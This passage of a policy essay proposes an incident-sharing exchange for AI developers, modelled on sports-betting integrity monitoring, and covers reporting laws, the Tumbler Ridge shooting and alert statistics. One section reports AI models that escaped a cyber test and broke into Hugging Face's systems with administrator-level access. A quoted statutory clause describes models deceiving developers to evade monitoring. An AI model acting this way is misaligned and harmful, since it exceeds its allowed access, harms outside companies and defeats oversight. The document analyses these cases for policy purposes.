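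But a government could use tips to make developers watch its critics. Each tip should therefore be in writing and name a suspected crime, and the coordinator should keep a log that an outside auditor can read. After receiving a tip, a developer can search its own accounts without giving the results to the police. OpenAI (2025) normally requires a subpoena, court order or warrant before it gives data to police, and provides only the data specified in it. It makes an exception for emergencies that involve a risk of death or serious injury. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* reports 28 emergency requests from governments in the first half of 2026.

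### Malta's review of operators that rarely report

In October 2026 the Malta Gaming Authority published a review of licensees that had filed few or no reports. Walsh's *MGA Review* (2026), a trade-press account, says many of them set low betting limits and avoided risky events such as some youth competitions. They probably had less to report than other operators.

Several, however, opened an internal investigation only when an outside monitor sent them an alert. An exchange can't work if every member waits for an alert, since someone has to notice the first case.

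Some international groups saw suspicious betting mainly under their foreign licences and didn't realise that they also had to tell Malta about related betting by customers under their Maltese licence. AI developers could easily make the same mistake, because one incident may require reports to Brussels, California and soon New York.

All the operators had some way to escalate a case, usually from traders or risk staff to the compliance team. But the written policies didn't always name the person responsible or explain how a case moved from detection to a report. Staff could describe steps that nobody had written down, which is a problem when those staff are away. An AI developer's policy should name the person who decides whether to report, a deputy, and every authority that might need to receive a report.

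None of the operators in the sample had a memorandum of understanding with a sports body, and Malta doesn't require one. Malta's authority can share personal data with sports bodies that have signed a data-sharing agreement with it, and IBIA signs memoranda for its members. Smaller AI developers could similarly rely on agreements that the coordinator negotiates. They would still have to file legally required reports themselves, unless the law let the coordinator file for them.

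The operators also asked for clearer guidance on what counts as suspicious. The authority replied that a rigid threshold could discourage reports of cases that deserve review. Massachusetts takes a middle course under the Code of Massachusetts Regulations, where each operator sets its own threshold for reporting suspicious betting to the authorities, but the gaming commission must approve it.

### What AI developers must report

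The EU's AI Act requires a report "without undue delay" after a serious incident involving one of the most capable general-purpose models. A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to a death, a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or serious harm to health, property or the environment. A voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets exact deadlines for companies that sign it.

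California's SB 53 applies to developers of the largest models and covers four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
- Harm results from a catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in one of a few listed ways, such as by giving expert help with a biological weapon.
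- A developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

New York's RAISE Act, as amended, largely follows California's definitions but sets a shorter deadline.

| Rule | In force | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
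|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | Serious incident | Without undue delay | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | As above |
| | | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | As above |
| | | Death | 10 days | As above |
| | | Other serious harm | 15 days | As above |
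| California, SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Critical safety incident | 15 days | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| | | The same, with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | A suitable authority, such as the police |
| New York, RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |

Under the code, the reporting period starts when a developer learns that its model was involved. In California, it starts when the developer discovers the incident. Malta's period for betting operators starts earlier than either, at the first sign of something irregular. An early start makes sense for betting because the operator has to explain only a few bets. A developer might need several days to work out whether its model contributed to a death, but it could send a short first notice and add the analysis later,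 as the code allows.

These rules contain little about misused accounts. The next table applies them to four cases. The answers are interpretations of the definitions, because no court has ruled on cases like these.

| Case | EU rules | California |
|---|---|---|
| A developer bans a user for violent conversations, and nobody has been hurt | No report | No report |
| A group copies a model through thousands of fraudulent accounts | Probably no report, since the group takes answers and not weights | No report |
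| A user kills one person with a model's help | Probably, if the model contributed | No report |
| A model under test breaks into another company's systems | Perhaps, within five days | Doubtful unless someone is injured |

Two other laws come closer to the betting rule. The first, a US federal law, requires online providers to report child sexual abuse material they find to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a clearing house that passes cases to the police. OpenAI sent it 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, about 700 a day. That volume is manageable partly because much of the material can be recognised without predicting what the user will do next.

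The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to inform the police promptly when they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety, including one that is likely to happen. It isn't settled whether a chatbot counts as a hosting service, but if it does, this duty would cover some misused accounts. A developer with European users should get legal advice on this before such a case arises.

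The White House has relied on voluntary commitments. AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on September 29, 2026. The accord is voluntary, so it creates no legal duty to report incidents.

The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, led by the Department of Homeland Security, to circulate warnings about AI security threats among operators of critical infrastructure. The centre is still a proposal, so developers can't yet name it as a recipient in their procedures. If it opens, developers could most easily send it information about attack techniques, because the Stored Communications Act limits what they can tell a government body about customers.

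### Tumbler Ridge

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that about 25 others were injured. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police.

The most direct account of that decision is a February 26 letter to Canada's AI minister from O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy. According to the letter, an automated system detected the account, and a human reviewer then had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI closed the account but did not identify "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for a referral.

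The letter doesn't describe what the user wrote, so outsiders can't judge from it whether the reviewer applied the threshold sensibly. OpenAI has said it considered alerting the police, according to the Associated Press (2026). The parents of a girl critically wounded in the shooting go much further than the letter, alleging that the company knew the shooter was planning a mass attack.

The ban also didn't keep her off ChatGPT. After her name became public, OpenAI found that she had used a second account, which its system for detecting banned users had missed. It then reported that account to the police. An exchange between developers wouldn't have fixed this, because both accounts were with OpenAI. Each developer needs to recognise its own returning users before it asks competitors to look for them.

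According to O'Leary, mental health and behavioural experts now help OpenAI with difficult cases, and reviewers can refer a case even if the user hasn't discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. OpenAI also promised direct contacts with the Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic reviews of its automatic thresholds. It says it would refer the June account if it found it today.

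OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, says the company notifies the police when conversations show an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. The risk must still be imminent, but a reviewer can now infer it from less explicit evidence. The Next Web (2026) called this a lower threshold, which seems fair, since the same account would now get a different result.

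A developer that changes its referral threshold also has good reason to recheck serious cases from the previous year. O'Leary wrote in the letter that OpenAI had begun refining its criteria with experts "several months ago", which was probably before the shooting. If the new criteria already covered the June account by then, rechecking closed cases might have led to a referral in time. This is only a possibility, because O'Leary didn't say when each change took effect or whether OpenAI reviewed any old cases.

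OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town of Tumbler Ridge in April for not alerting law enforcement (Michigan Public, 2026). British Columbia's premier called the apology "grossly insufficient". Families filed seven lawsuits that month, and survivors filed another 30 around the start of September (The New York Times, 2026). The provincial government supported the additional claims and said it was exploring its own legal options (Government of British Columbia, 2026). It has since sued OpenAI in California, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026).

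British Columbia's attorney general has also asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI* (2026). The provincial privacy commissioner has ordered OpenAI to produce documents for an investigation. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reported in October that the company had asked a court to review the order.

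### Missed threats and false reports

One reason to report sooner is that the police may already know that the person owns guns or has threatened a classmate, while a reviewer sees little beyond a violent conversation. Neither may have enough to act on alone, much like the operators in the Qatar tennis match that each held one or two accounts. A visit that finds nothing also does little harm compared with eight deaths, although nobody can say whether a visit in June 2025 would have prevented them.

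But violent people are so rare among chatbot users that even a careful filter would mostly flag harmless ones, including novelists, angry teenagers and people frightened by their own thoughts. A police visit can go badly wrong, especially for someone in a mental health crisis. Some people would also stop telling a chatbot about violent feelings if they expected it to lead to the police, and the chatbot could then no longer direct them to help. In some countries the police might treat a political opponent's anger as a threat.

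Developers face more pressure to report users than to avoid false reports. Dozens of people have sued OpenAI for failing to report a user, but a person reported wrongly may never learn why the police came. A company that mainly wants to avoid lawsuits will report too much, and a law that punished missed reports but not false ones would make this worse.

Psychotherapists face a similar problem. In 1976 California's Supreme Court held that a therapist who believes a patient seriously threatens someone must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. The comparison supports giving AI companies some duty too, but a therapist has met the patient, has professional training and sees a small number of people. A reviewer at an AI company may have only a few pages of text from a stranger, and the text could be fiction, such as a film script.

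The disagreement depends largely on how often reviewers are right and on what the police do with their reports. Developers could help measure reviewers' accuracy by publishing how many users they refer to the police over possible violence, but they would need the police to tell them how many of those users turned out to be dangerous. OpenAI has taken a first step by promising to work with Canada on transparency about its reports.

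Until better evidence exists, a reasonable compromise is to set a fairly low threshold for expert review and a higher one for giving the police a name. The developer would quickly send a worrying conversation to someone trained in assessing violence, who could look at the user's other conversations and any second account. The reviewer would refer a credible danger to life to the police even if the user had not stated a date or target. When it is unclear whether the user is dangerous, the developer could offer crisis support. OpenAI already notifies some parents when a teenager shows signs of acute distress, and in April it announced a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact.

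The Massachusetts betting rule offers a way to set the reporting threshold. A developer could propose its criteria, and an independent public body could approve them after hearing from the police, mental health experts and civil liberties groups. OpenAI consulted experts on its criteria but made the final choice itself. Approval would also give a developer some defence against accusations of reporting too much or too little.

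American law limits how far a developer can lower its threshold for reporting to police. The emergency exception in the Stored Communications Act applies when the danger can't wait. A developer that fears an attack sometime in the next year may not be allowed to show the conversation to American police. It can save the records in case the police bring a warrant, but the police won't know to ask for one. Congress could allow developers to send police a short notice in such cases, with a judge deciding whether the police may see more.

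When developers share alerts through an exchange, the one that has the record of the conversation should make the referral to the police. If several developers hold parts of the case, one of them should lead, so that the police don't mistake multiple reports of the same evidence for independent confirmation. But none of them should wait for the others when someone's life may be in danger.

### When the developer's own model is the attacker

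In the Hugging Face case of July 2026, OpenAI had no user to report because its own models had broken in during a test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an unreleased research model was mainly responsible and that OpenAI's agents also gained administrator-level access to part of the company's cloud systems.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 but didn't know whose model was behind it, according to a timeline by the programmer Simon Willison. OpenAI said publicly on July 21 that the models were its own. The companies' security teams had each noticed the activity before they contacted each other, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*. Techzine's *OpenAI test leads to incident at Hugging Face* says it took a joint investigation to establish the attack's source.

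For those five days, anyone reading Hugging Face's notice had to consider that a criminal might be using the same agent elsewhere. The two companies must have spoken before July 21, so Hugging Face knew more than the public by then. But a developer that finds its own model attacking someone should tell the victim within hours, even if it can't yet explain how the attack happened.

The times in this table are suggestions for a similar incident.

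| Who needs to know | What they need first | When |
|---|---|---|
| The staff running the test | That the model has left the test environment | Immediately, so they can stop it |
| The company under attack | Whose model it is, and a contact who can help | Within hours |
| The authorities | A short factual notice | Within a day, with details later |
| Other developers | Enough to check their own tests for the same weakness | Within two days |
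| Customers whose data the model reached | What was exposed and what they should change | As soon as the company can identify them |
| The public | What happened and whether the danger is over | Once publishing won't help another attacker |

The law would have required little of this. The EU code might have called for a report within five days, if the AI Office counted the break-in as a serious cybersecurity breach and an unreleased model fell within the rules. California's law would probably not have applied, since nobody was hurt and the models' behaviour was unlikely to count as deceiving OpenAI. If the attack exposed Europeans' personal data, the GDPR would normally have given Hugging Face 72 hours to tell a privacy regulator.

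The AI Kill Switch Act, which two representatives introduced in Congress on July 23, has a similar gap. It cites the Hugging Face incident as an example, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that the bill's reporting rule covers only a few kinds of event, such as ten or more deaths or $100 million in damage, and only "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. OpenAI's models escaped during a test, so the rule might not have covered the incident the bill cites. The draft dates from July 13, before Hugging Face had disclosed anything. Congress could close the gap by exempting a test only while its effects stay inside the test environment.

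The warning signs that Axios describes came weeks before the break-in, when there was no outside victim and probably nothing that these laws would have required OpenAI to report. An exchange is better suited to such near misses. A developer could tell the others that a model had got further than expected, and they could check their own tests that week. The Frontier Model Forum warns that alerting other members could automatically count as an official report. Developers will share warnings more readily if it doesn't, and they would still have the same duty to report actual incidents.

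The exchange should also have a form for victims who know about an attack but not whose model is responsible. The coordinator would accept the form from any company, member or not, and ask every developer to check its running tests and its customers' activity. If the attack is still in progress, the company should get a reply within an hour or two.

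## Deciding who joins, who runs it and who pays

Whoever employs the coordinator may prefer more alerts, fewer alerts, or alerts about particular companies. Sports betting has three models: an association owned by operators, a commercial firm, and a unit inside the regulator. The US government's planned AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center would be a fourth, in which government and industry work together.

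| | Who pays | Independence | Access to data | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members' association (IBIA) | Member operators | Separate secretariat, but operators run the association | Members' own betting records, through their replies | Towards the interests of licensed operators |
| Commercial firm (Sportradar) | Mostly its other customers | Answers to shareholders | Odds from over 600 bookmakers and account-level data from hundreds | Towards winning contracts and keeping clients |
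| Regulator's unit (Britain) | Licensed operators, through compulsory fees | No operator can stop paying | Whatever licensees must report, but little from abroad | Towards domestic cases |
| Public and private centre (planned) | Probably taxpayers, perhaps with members' fees | Depends on who controls it | What companies volunteer, plus government intelligence | Towards national security |

### What each model gets wrong

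IBIA's members gain directly from its alerts. AGCO's *Sport and event betting integrity*, which sets out Ontario's rules, lets an operator that receives a report of suspicious activity cancel bets or withhold winnings, as long as its terms reserve that right and it acts in good faith. This gives operators a good reason to take part, but it also tempts them to call bets suspicious just because they lost money on them. IBIA's own review is supposed to prevent that.

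IBIA also campaigns for regulated betting and, in its *Code of Conduct*, expects members to promote it as a key part of defeating match-fixing. Its alert figures are therefore also lobbying material. The Frontier Model Forum has a policy against lobbying, according to its director, Meserole. An AI exchange should have the same policy, or legislators will wonder whether each rise in alerts is part of a campaign.

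Commercial monitors have drawn the harshest criticism. Some also sell the live match data that bookmakers need to take bets during play. In Play the Game's *Introducing the sports betting data supply chain and the predatory integrity industry* (2023), a Ukrainian football official compares this to putting a cigarette maker in charge of cancer surveillance. The investigation found that more than half of the European football games open to live betting were semi-professional, amateur, youth or regional. More than half of the games Sportradar found suspicious in 2022 were from the third tier or below. These figures show that the data companies earn money from many of the matches most in need of monitoring, though not that a lower-league game is more likely to be fixed, since such games made up most of the market anyway.

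Play the Game also alleges that some data companies have exaggerated their alerts to win contracts, but it doesn't name them. Its best example compares two monitors' findings in Australia. In 2023, the lotteries' monitor, ULIS, which doesn't sell live data, found more problems there than in all but three other countries. A data company had found none there the year before. Because the findings cover different years, the gap might partly reflect a real change in the number of problems.

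Sportradar gives leagues its monitoring for free, so the rest of its business has to pay for it. Sportradar's *2024 Annual Report* warns investors that a significant amount of the company's revenue comes indirectly from places that require no licence or have limited regulation. *MW is Short Sportradar Group AG (SRAD US)*, published by the investment firm Muddy Waters in April 2026, says that the firm's investigators posed as a new bookmaker targeting four countries that ban online gambling, and that a Sportradar salesperson offered to introduce them to an illegal Chinese operator.

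Muddy Waters had bet on Sportradar's share price falling, so it profits if people believe the allegations. Sportradar's chief executive called them "unfounded", and the company says it checks who owns its partners and screens them against sanctions lists (Front Office Sports, *Sportradar Refutes Claims That It Works With Illegal Gambling Companies*, 2026). Even if the allegations are true, they concern Sportradar's customers and don't show that the company ever suppressed an alert.

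The commercial model does pay for a lot of work that a small non-profit would struggle to match. Sportradar reports that 59 bookmakers belonged to its own exchange in 2025, that the exchange shared and corroborated 395 alerts, and that its staff gave more than 1,600 free hours to police, public bodies, charities and academics.

The Gambling Commission, Britain's regulator, has run its Sports Betting Intelligence Unit since 2010, according to the *Sports Betting Intelligence Unit terms of reference* (2018). A regulator can do things that an association can't. For example, the Commission's investigation into betting on the general election led to cheating charges against 15 people, according to its *Annual report and accounts 2024 to 2025*. But the unit can take a case only if the event, the people involved or the operator's licence has a British connection.

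The industry pays for this model too. Operators' annual licence fees brought in £25.22 million in 2024–25, about a third of it from betting, according to the Gambling Commission's *Annual report 2024 to 2025*. That money funds the whole Commission, and an operator can't withhold it after a decision it dislikes. But one option in the government's *Proposed changes to Gambling Commission fees* would reserve part of a fee increase for tackling illegal markets and "protecting licensed operators' revenue". A regulator can also come to see the companies that fund it as the ones it should protect.

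For AI, a further problem with both models that involve government is that a developer won't describe a working attack to an agency if a records request could release the description. Meserole asked Congress to clarify when information that companies volunteer to agencies might become public.

Singh argues in the competition-policy publication ProMarket for a supervised public centre. He or she criticises Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave more than 40 companies early access to a model so that they could find security flaws. The companies included Google but not OpenAI, Meta or many smaller security firms, and Singh found it unclear how Anthropic had chosen them. Private groups do tend to favour companies their founders already know. But a centre under the US Department of Homeland Security would probably struggle to win the trust of foreign developers.

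### Ontario's conflict rule, applied to AI

Ontario requires every operator to use a registered monitor. A monitor may not have any "perceived or real" conflict of interest, such as being an operator or an oddsmaker. Perceived conflicts matter because competitors won't send sensitive information to a body they distrust, even if the distrust is unfair.

The rule doesn't mention sports data companies, though Play the Game describes it as a ban on them. Sportradar isn't on an earlier AGCO list of registered monitors, but it may never have applied. IBIA is on the list, so the regulator evidently accepts a monitor run by operators, provided the monitor itself doesn't take bets.

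An AI exchange should be a members' association too, because the evidence is in the developers' own records and the law restricts what they can give a government. But it needs stricter rules than IBIA's, because six large companies can dominate an association more easily than 90 operators can. The coordinator shouldn't train or sell AI models, own shares in a member or sell monitoring services to one. People independent of the developers should hold most of the board's seats. IBIA's board can suspend or expel members, and developers shouldn't make that decision about a competitor.

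The total cost might be a few million dollars a year, which is modest for companies of this size. That would cover analysts, lawyers, secure systems and enough staff to circulate an urgent alert within an hour. Someone would have to be on duty for all 168 hours of the week, which takes at least five people once holidays are counted. Members should pay in proportion to revenue and commit for several years, so that none can threaten to leave over an embarrassing alert. The Forum already asks members to commit funding for at least three years, according to a copy of its membership terms on Longterm Wiki.

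### Why silence can pay

A betting operator usually gains by reporting. If it is holding €20,000 in suspicious winnings, and there is a 30% chance that other members' replies will give it grounds to keep the money, sending an alert is worth an average of €6,000 for perhaps an hour's work. When Virgin Bet joined IBIA, its marketing director said licensing increasingly focused on integrity because corruption was a serious risk to all operators, according to SBC News' *Virgin Bet demonstrates integrity commitment with IBIA membership* (2019). Where a licence requires reporting, an operator that fails to report also risks losing its licence.

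Distillation gives AI developers a similar financial motive, but most other misuse harms people outside the company. A developer that reports it uses staff time, risks a lawsuit from a wrongly accused customer, and may look as though it attracts more dangerous users than its competitors. Not reporting is also risky, as the lawsuits against OpenAI over Tumbler Ridge show, but only if the harm happens and someone traces it back to the developer.

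Suppose six developers each find one serious case a year. Reporting a case costs the finder $5,000 in staff time, plus an expected $10,000 from a 1% chance of a $1 million lawsuit or scandal. The warning saves each of the other five developers $6,000 and prevents $100,000 of harm to the public.

If all six report, each receives five warnings worth $30,000 in total, spends $15,000 on reporting and ends up $15,000 ahead. A developer that stays silent while the others report keeps the full $30,000. Staying silent saves a developer $15,000 whatever the others do. If all six stay silent for this reason, none gains anything and the public suffers $600,000 of avoidable harm.

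The table shows how different rules change one developer's result when the other five report.

| Rule | If it reports | If it stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| None | $15,000 | $30,000 |
| Legal duty, with a 10% chance of a $200,000 fine for silence | $15,000 | $10,000 |
| Only members that report receive warnings | $15,000 | $0 |
| Legal protection and anonymity remove the $10,000 risk | $25,000 | $30,000 |
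| Statistics cost a silent member $6,000 in reputation | $15,000 | $24,000 |
| Protection and statistics together | $25,000 | $24,000 |

Protection from liability, which companies request most often, isn't enough alone here because the developer still pays $5,000 to help other people. A legal duty works if the authority has a realistic chance of discovering hidden cases. If that chance is 10%, the fine has to exceed $150,000.

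Reserving warnings for contributors is the strongest rule in the table, but it works only if enough other members report. If only two others do, a contributor spends $15,000 to receive warnings worth $12,000 and would do better to stay out. A contributor needs at least three others to report, so an exchange with this rule should start with at least four committed members. It would also be wrong to withhold a warning about a weapon from a developer because it had not contributed. The coordinator should send urgent dangers to everyone and reserve other benefits, such as collections of jailbreaks and test data, for contributors. A thorough search and an honest "no match" should count as a contribution, because a small developer may have nothing to report.

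IBIA's quarterly response rates put pressure on members to answer alerts, but they don't show when a member failed to send one. For AI developers, an outside auditor could look for unsent alerts by checking a sample of each developer's closed cases and publishing how many the developer should have reported.

These smaller incentives would do little to encourage reporting of an incident like the one at Hugging Face, where the developer would be reporting its own failure. The embarrassment could cost the developer millions, and a legal duty is probably the only rule in the table that could outweigh that cost.

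### Companies outside the exchange

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, according to the Forum. Meserole named the same six members in June 2026 and said all of them had signed the sharing agreement. In February the Forum had said it intended to pilot sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies. It doesn't seem to have announced a seventh member or any pilot results since then. xAI is one obvious gap, since US agencies allege that DeepSeek distilled xAI's Grok as well as models from three Forum members.

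In betting, the main outsiders are offshore operators, which take bets from countries where they have no licence. A fixer can bet with them to avoid IBIA's members. Monitors can still follow the odds these operators publish, and a sudden move may be a sign of fixing. An AI developer outside the exchange publishes nothing comparable, so members can't tell whether a user they banned has moved there.

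**Small developers** may not be able to afford a three-year commitment or a contact who can be reached at any hour. If large companies' safeguards improve, some misuse will probably move to small developers. They should be able to receive urgent alerts free and reply during working hours, in return for undergoing basic security checks. Larger members would benefit by learning where banned users had gone.

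**Foreign developers** are harder to include. Meserole said that companies need clearer guidance on what export control and antitrust law allow them to share. Sharing could also help a competitor that is copying a member's model. A report on how to detect distillation would be very useful to DeepSeek or Moonshot if the allegations against them are true. The exchange should not exclude everyone outside the United States, though, because a European developer may hold part of the evidence and present no such risk. It should admit companies by published standards for security and conduct, which would also reduce the antitrust risk of excluding some of them. If a developer fails those standards, the coordinator could still send it a short warning when lives are in danger, without explaining how the users were detected.

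**Downloadable models** have no operator who could join an exchange when people run them on their own machines, and the exchange can't detect this use. But it can include companies that host such models for customers, since they control the servers and may see signs of misuse. IBIA has widened its network in a similar way by admitting IMG Arena, which distributes sports data, and setting up a forum for payment providers in Brazil.

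### How many members are too many

Each new member may have evidence that the others lack, but it may also leak what they share. If each member has an independent 1% chance of a serious leak in a year, the chance of at least one such leak is about 6% with six members and 60% with 90. IBIA can accept a large membership partly because a betting alert is much less useful to a fixer once the match is over. A method for getting round a model's safeguards, however, can stay dangerous for months.

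The exchange therefore needs two levels of access. All members could receive alerts about users, with only the indicators they need for a search. Only developers that have passed a stricter security audit and whose models might have the same weakness should receive working attack methods. Developers of any size could qualify for this second level, and any of them could lose it after a leak.

Play the Game proposes a public alert system for betting, in which players and fans could see how the odds moved on their matches. This would prevent anyone from suppressing an alert to please a client, and it is feasible because odds are already public. A public system for AI alerts would expose private customers and give attackers useful information, so the exchange should publish statistics and audits instead.

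### When several monitors compete

When monitors compete, a sports body can replace one that does poor work, and a second monitor may find what the first missed or ignored, as the Australian figures might show. But an operator that must use a monitor may choose the one that asks the fewest questions. Monitors that compete by advertising how many alerts they raise also have a reason to raise weak ones.

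Ohio limits some of these problems. Its Administrative Code requires monitors to share even reports of unusual activity with each other, and to accept betting data in a format the regulator has approved. A common format makes it easier for an operator to change monitors.

AI developers may soon have both the Forum's exchange and the Open Secure AI Alliance's. Meserole would rather strengthen existing channels than create new ones, which would avoid duplication but would also suit the Forum, since it already runs one. If there are several exchanges, they should at least agree on a form and on what "serious" means. The Forum has made a start with a shared scale for rating how badly someone has bypassed a model's cyber safeguards. Amazon said, in a statement quoted by the Forum, that the industry had no agreed method before.

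A common format would also prevent false corroboration. Suppose developer A reports a group of accounts to two exchanges, and each sends its own version to developer B. B may think that two companies found the group independently, count the same evidence twice, and become far more confident than it should be. Every alert should keep the same reference number on every exchange, and anyone who writes a new alert based on it should include that number.

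## Measuring whether the system detects anything

An exchange can have good rules and members who respond promptly and still find nothing that its members wouldn't have found alone. Betting monitors have published alert counts for years, and some of their alerts have led to criminal cases. The cases are more useful than the counts for judging whether the monitoring detects anything.

### Two monitors, two trends

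IBIA sent authorities 236 suspicious betting alerts in 2021, 285 in 2022, 187 in 2023, 232 in 2024 and 300 in 2025 (*Sports Betting Integrity Report 2025*). In 2026 it sent 70 in the first quarter (*Q1 Integrity Report 2026*), 76 in the second (*Q2 Integrity Report 2026*) and 67 in the third, for a total of 213, slightly fewer than the 227 in the same months of 2025. IBIA's members cover more than 1.5 million events a year, so in 2025 it sent about one alert for every 5,000 events.

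Sportradar's *Integrity in Action 2025* (2026) counts 1,116 suspicious matches in 2025, 1% fewer than the year before. IBIA's count rose by 29% in the same year. The table compares the two counts for the five sports in which Sportradar found the most suspicious matches.

| 2025 | IBIA alerts | Sportradar suspicious matches |
|---|---|---|
| Football | 110 | 618 |
| Basketball | 27 | 233 |
| Tennis | 74 | 78 |
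| Table tennis | 34 | 65 |
| Cricket | 6 | 59 |
| All sports | 300 | 1,116 |

Sportradar and IBIA have almost the same number of cases in tennis, but Sportradar has nearly six times as many in football and ten times as many in cricket. If Sportradar were only more sensitive, the gap would be similar in every sport. Coverage explains part of the difference, since Sportradar also follows the odds at many bookmakers that don't belong to IBIA.

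Sportradar counts matches, while IBIA counts alerts, and one group of fixers can cause many alerts. IBIA's esports alerts fell from 48 in the second quarter of 2024 to 12 in the third, and SoloAzar reported that IBIA attributed the earlier rise mainly to a single linked case. Those 48 alerts were a fifth of IBIA's total for 2024.

Each organisation explains its figures in a way that reflects well on it. IBIA's *Football and tennis continue to dominate suspicious betting activity* (2026) attributes the rise in alerts to wider coverage and better analysis. Sportradar attributes its fall in suspicious matches to a larger network and better information-sharing. Both explanations could be true, but if more alerts show good monitoring and fewer suspicious matches show good prevention, neither a rise nor a fall could count against a monitor.

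Sportradar's reported fall, from 1,128 in 2024 to 1,116 in 2025, is also too small to mean much. The company first reported 1,108 for 2024, according to Front Office Sports' *Sports Betting Is Growing, but Match-Fixing Continues to Drop* (2025), and 2025 was a slight rise from that figure. The 2025 figure may also go up as analysts finish old cases.

The company also reports a lower rate of suspicious matches, one in 709 instead of one in 608. Since the number of suspicious matches hardly changed, nearly all of this drop comes from monitoring more matches. The rate implies about 791,000 matches, but Sportradar's *Sports Integrity Strengthens as Global Match-Fixing Declines in 2025* (2026) says the company monitored more than a million events. Perhaps the rate leaves some events out. Adding many table tennis matches, of which Sportradar suspects only one in 3,700, would lower the overall rate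 even if fixers carried on as before.

In Focus Gaming News' *Higher alert volumes in mature markets often indicate stronger detection capability* (2026), IBIA's chief executive, Khalid Ali, says that the rise to 300 alerts shouldn't be read as a direct sign of more corruption, and that an alert is the start of an investigation. The Gambling Commission's *Sports betting integrity reports and engagement* describes the British regulator's own count of reports as one indicator of both risk and vigilance. The Commission received 509, 443, 501 and 587 reports in the four years to March 2026, and its intelligence unit dealt with 111, 96, 150 and 173 licensed operators in those years. The two figures fell and rose together, which fits the idea that reports depend on how many operators are paying attention, though four years of data can't prove it.

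None of these figures measures how much match-fixing occurs. A rise in alerts could mean more fixing, more monitoring or one busy match-fixing ring, and nobody can tell which from the total.

### Why 54 out of 300 isn't a success rate

IBIA also says that its data helped to prove 54 matches corrupt in 2025. The authorities announced those results in 2025, but the alerts behind them may be years older. The tennis match in Qatar, for example, took place in December 2021, and Parker ruled on it in 2023. Dividing 54 by 300 to get 18% therefore doesn't show what share of alerts are right. If all 54 matches had come from 2023's 187 alerts, the same calculation would give 29%.

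The numerator and denominator are mismatched in other ways too. Partners now trigger about 40% of IBIA's cases, so its data can help prove a fix that no member noticed first. The remaining alerts aren't all mistakes, because some are still under investigation and some concern events that nobody has much power to investigate. In 2025, 29 of the 74 tennis alerts were about events outside the main professional tours.

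IBIA's report also gives a figure of 24, labelled as alerts involved in sanctions. The breakdown shows that it counts those punished: 16 players, six umpires, an esports team and a football club. IBIA's press release correctly describes them as players, teams and officials. Dividing 24 by 300 would make even less sense, because 24 is not a count of alerts.

Calculating a real success rate would require following a fixed group of alerts. IBIA could publish how many of its 236 alerts from 2021 have since led to proven match-fixing, how many were cleared by investigators and how many are still open. Most of those cases should have had time to finish by now.

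### How three American cases came to light

Individual cases give a better idea of what monitoring achieves, because court records and league statements put dates on them.

The fastest case was that of Jontay Porter, a basketball player with the Toronto Raptors. On March 20, 2024, Porter left a game after less than three minutes, claiming illness. Someone had placed an $80,000 combination bet that he would fall short of set statistics, which would have paid $1.1 million. Licensed operators and the monitor US Integrity flagged the betting, and the operator that took the bet froze it, according to Legal Sports Report's *NBA Bans Jontay Porter For Life Over Major Betting Violations*. The NBA opened an investigation within days (Fortune (2024)) and banned him for life on April 17, four weeks after the game. In July Porter pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud.

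But the suspect bets had started on January 26, according to On3's *Former NBA player Jontay Porter pleads guilty to conspiracy*. The league said it began investigating when it learned about the March game. If nobody had flagged the January bets before then, the scheme ran for almost eight weeks, and a gambler's greed may have helped end it as much as the monitoring did.

In Terry Rozier's case, the Biloxi bettor placed all 30 bets within 46 minutes (Bona's *NBA, Feds investigate Rozier betting activity*), and US Integrity sent its warning the same afternoon, hours before the game. But federal agents did not arrest Rozier until October 2025, 31 months later. Prosecutors allege that Rozier had told a friend he would leave the game early. The NBA had lacked the evidence to punish Rozier but never formally closed its own case, according to NBC Sports' *NBA investigation never cleared Terry Rozier*.

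The third case concerns two baseball pitchers with the Cleveland Guardians, Emmanuel Clase and Luis Ortiz. Some operators take bets on a single pitch, such as a bet that it will miss the strike zone. In June 2025 the monitor IC360 warned operators about bets in Ohio, New York and New Jersey on two pitches Ortiz threw, on June 15 and June 27. The league put both pitchers on leave in July and says it contacted federal law enforcement when it began investigating, according to KMIT. Prosecutors unsealed an indictment on November 9 (Fortune, 2025).

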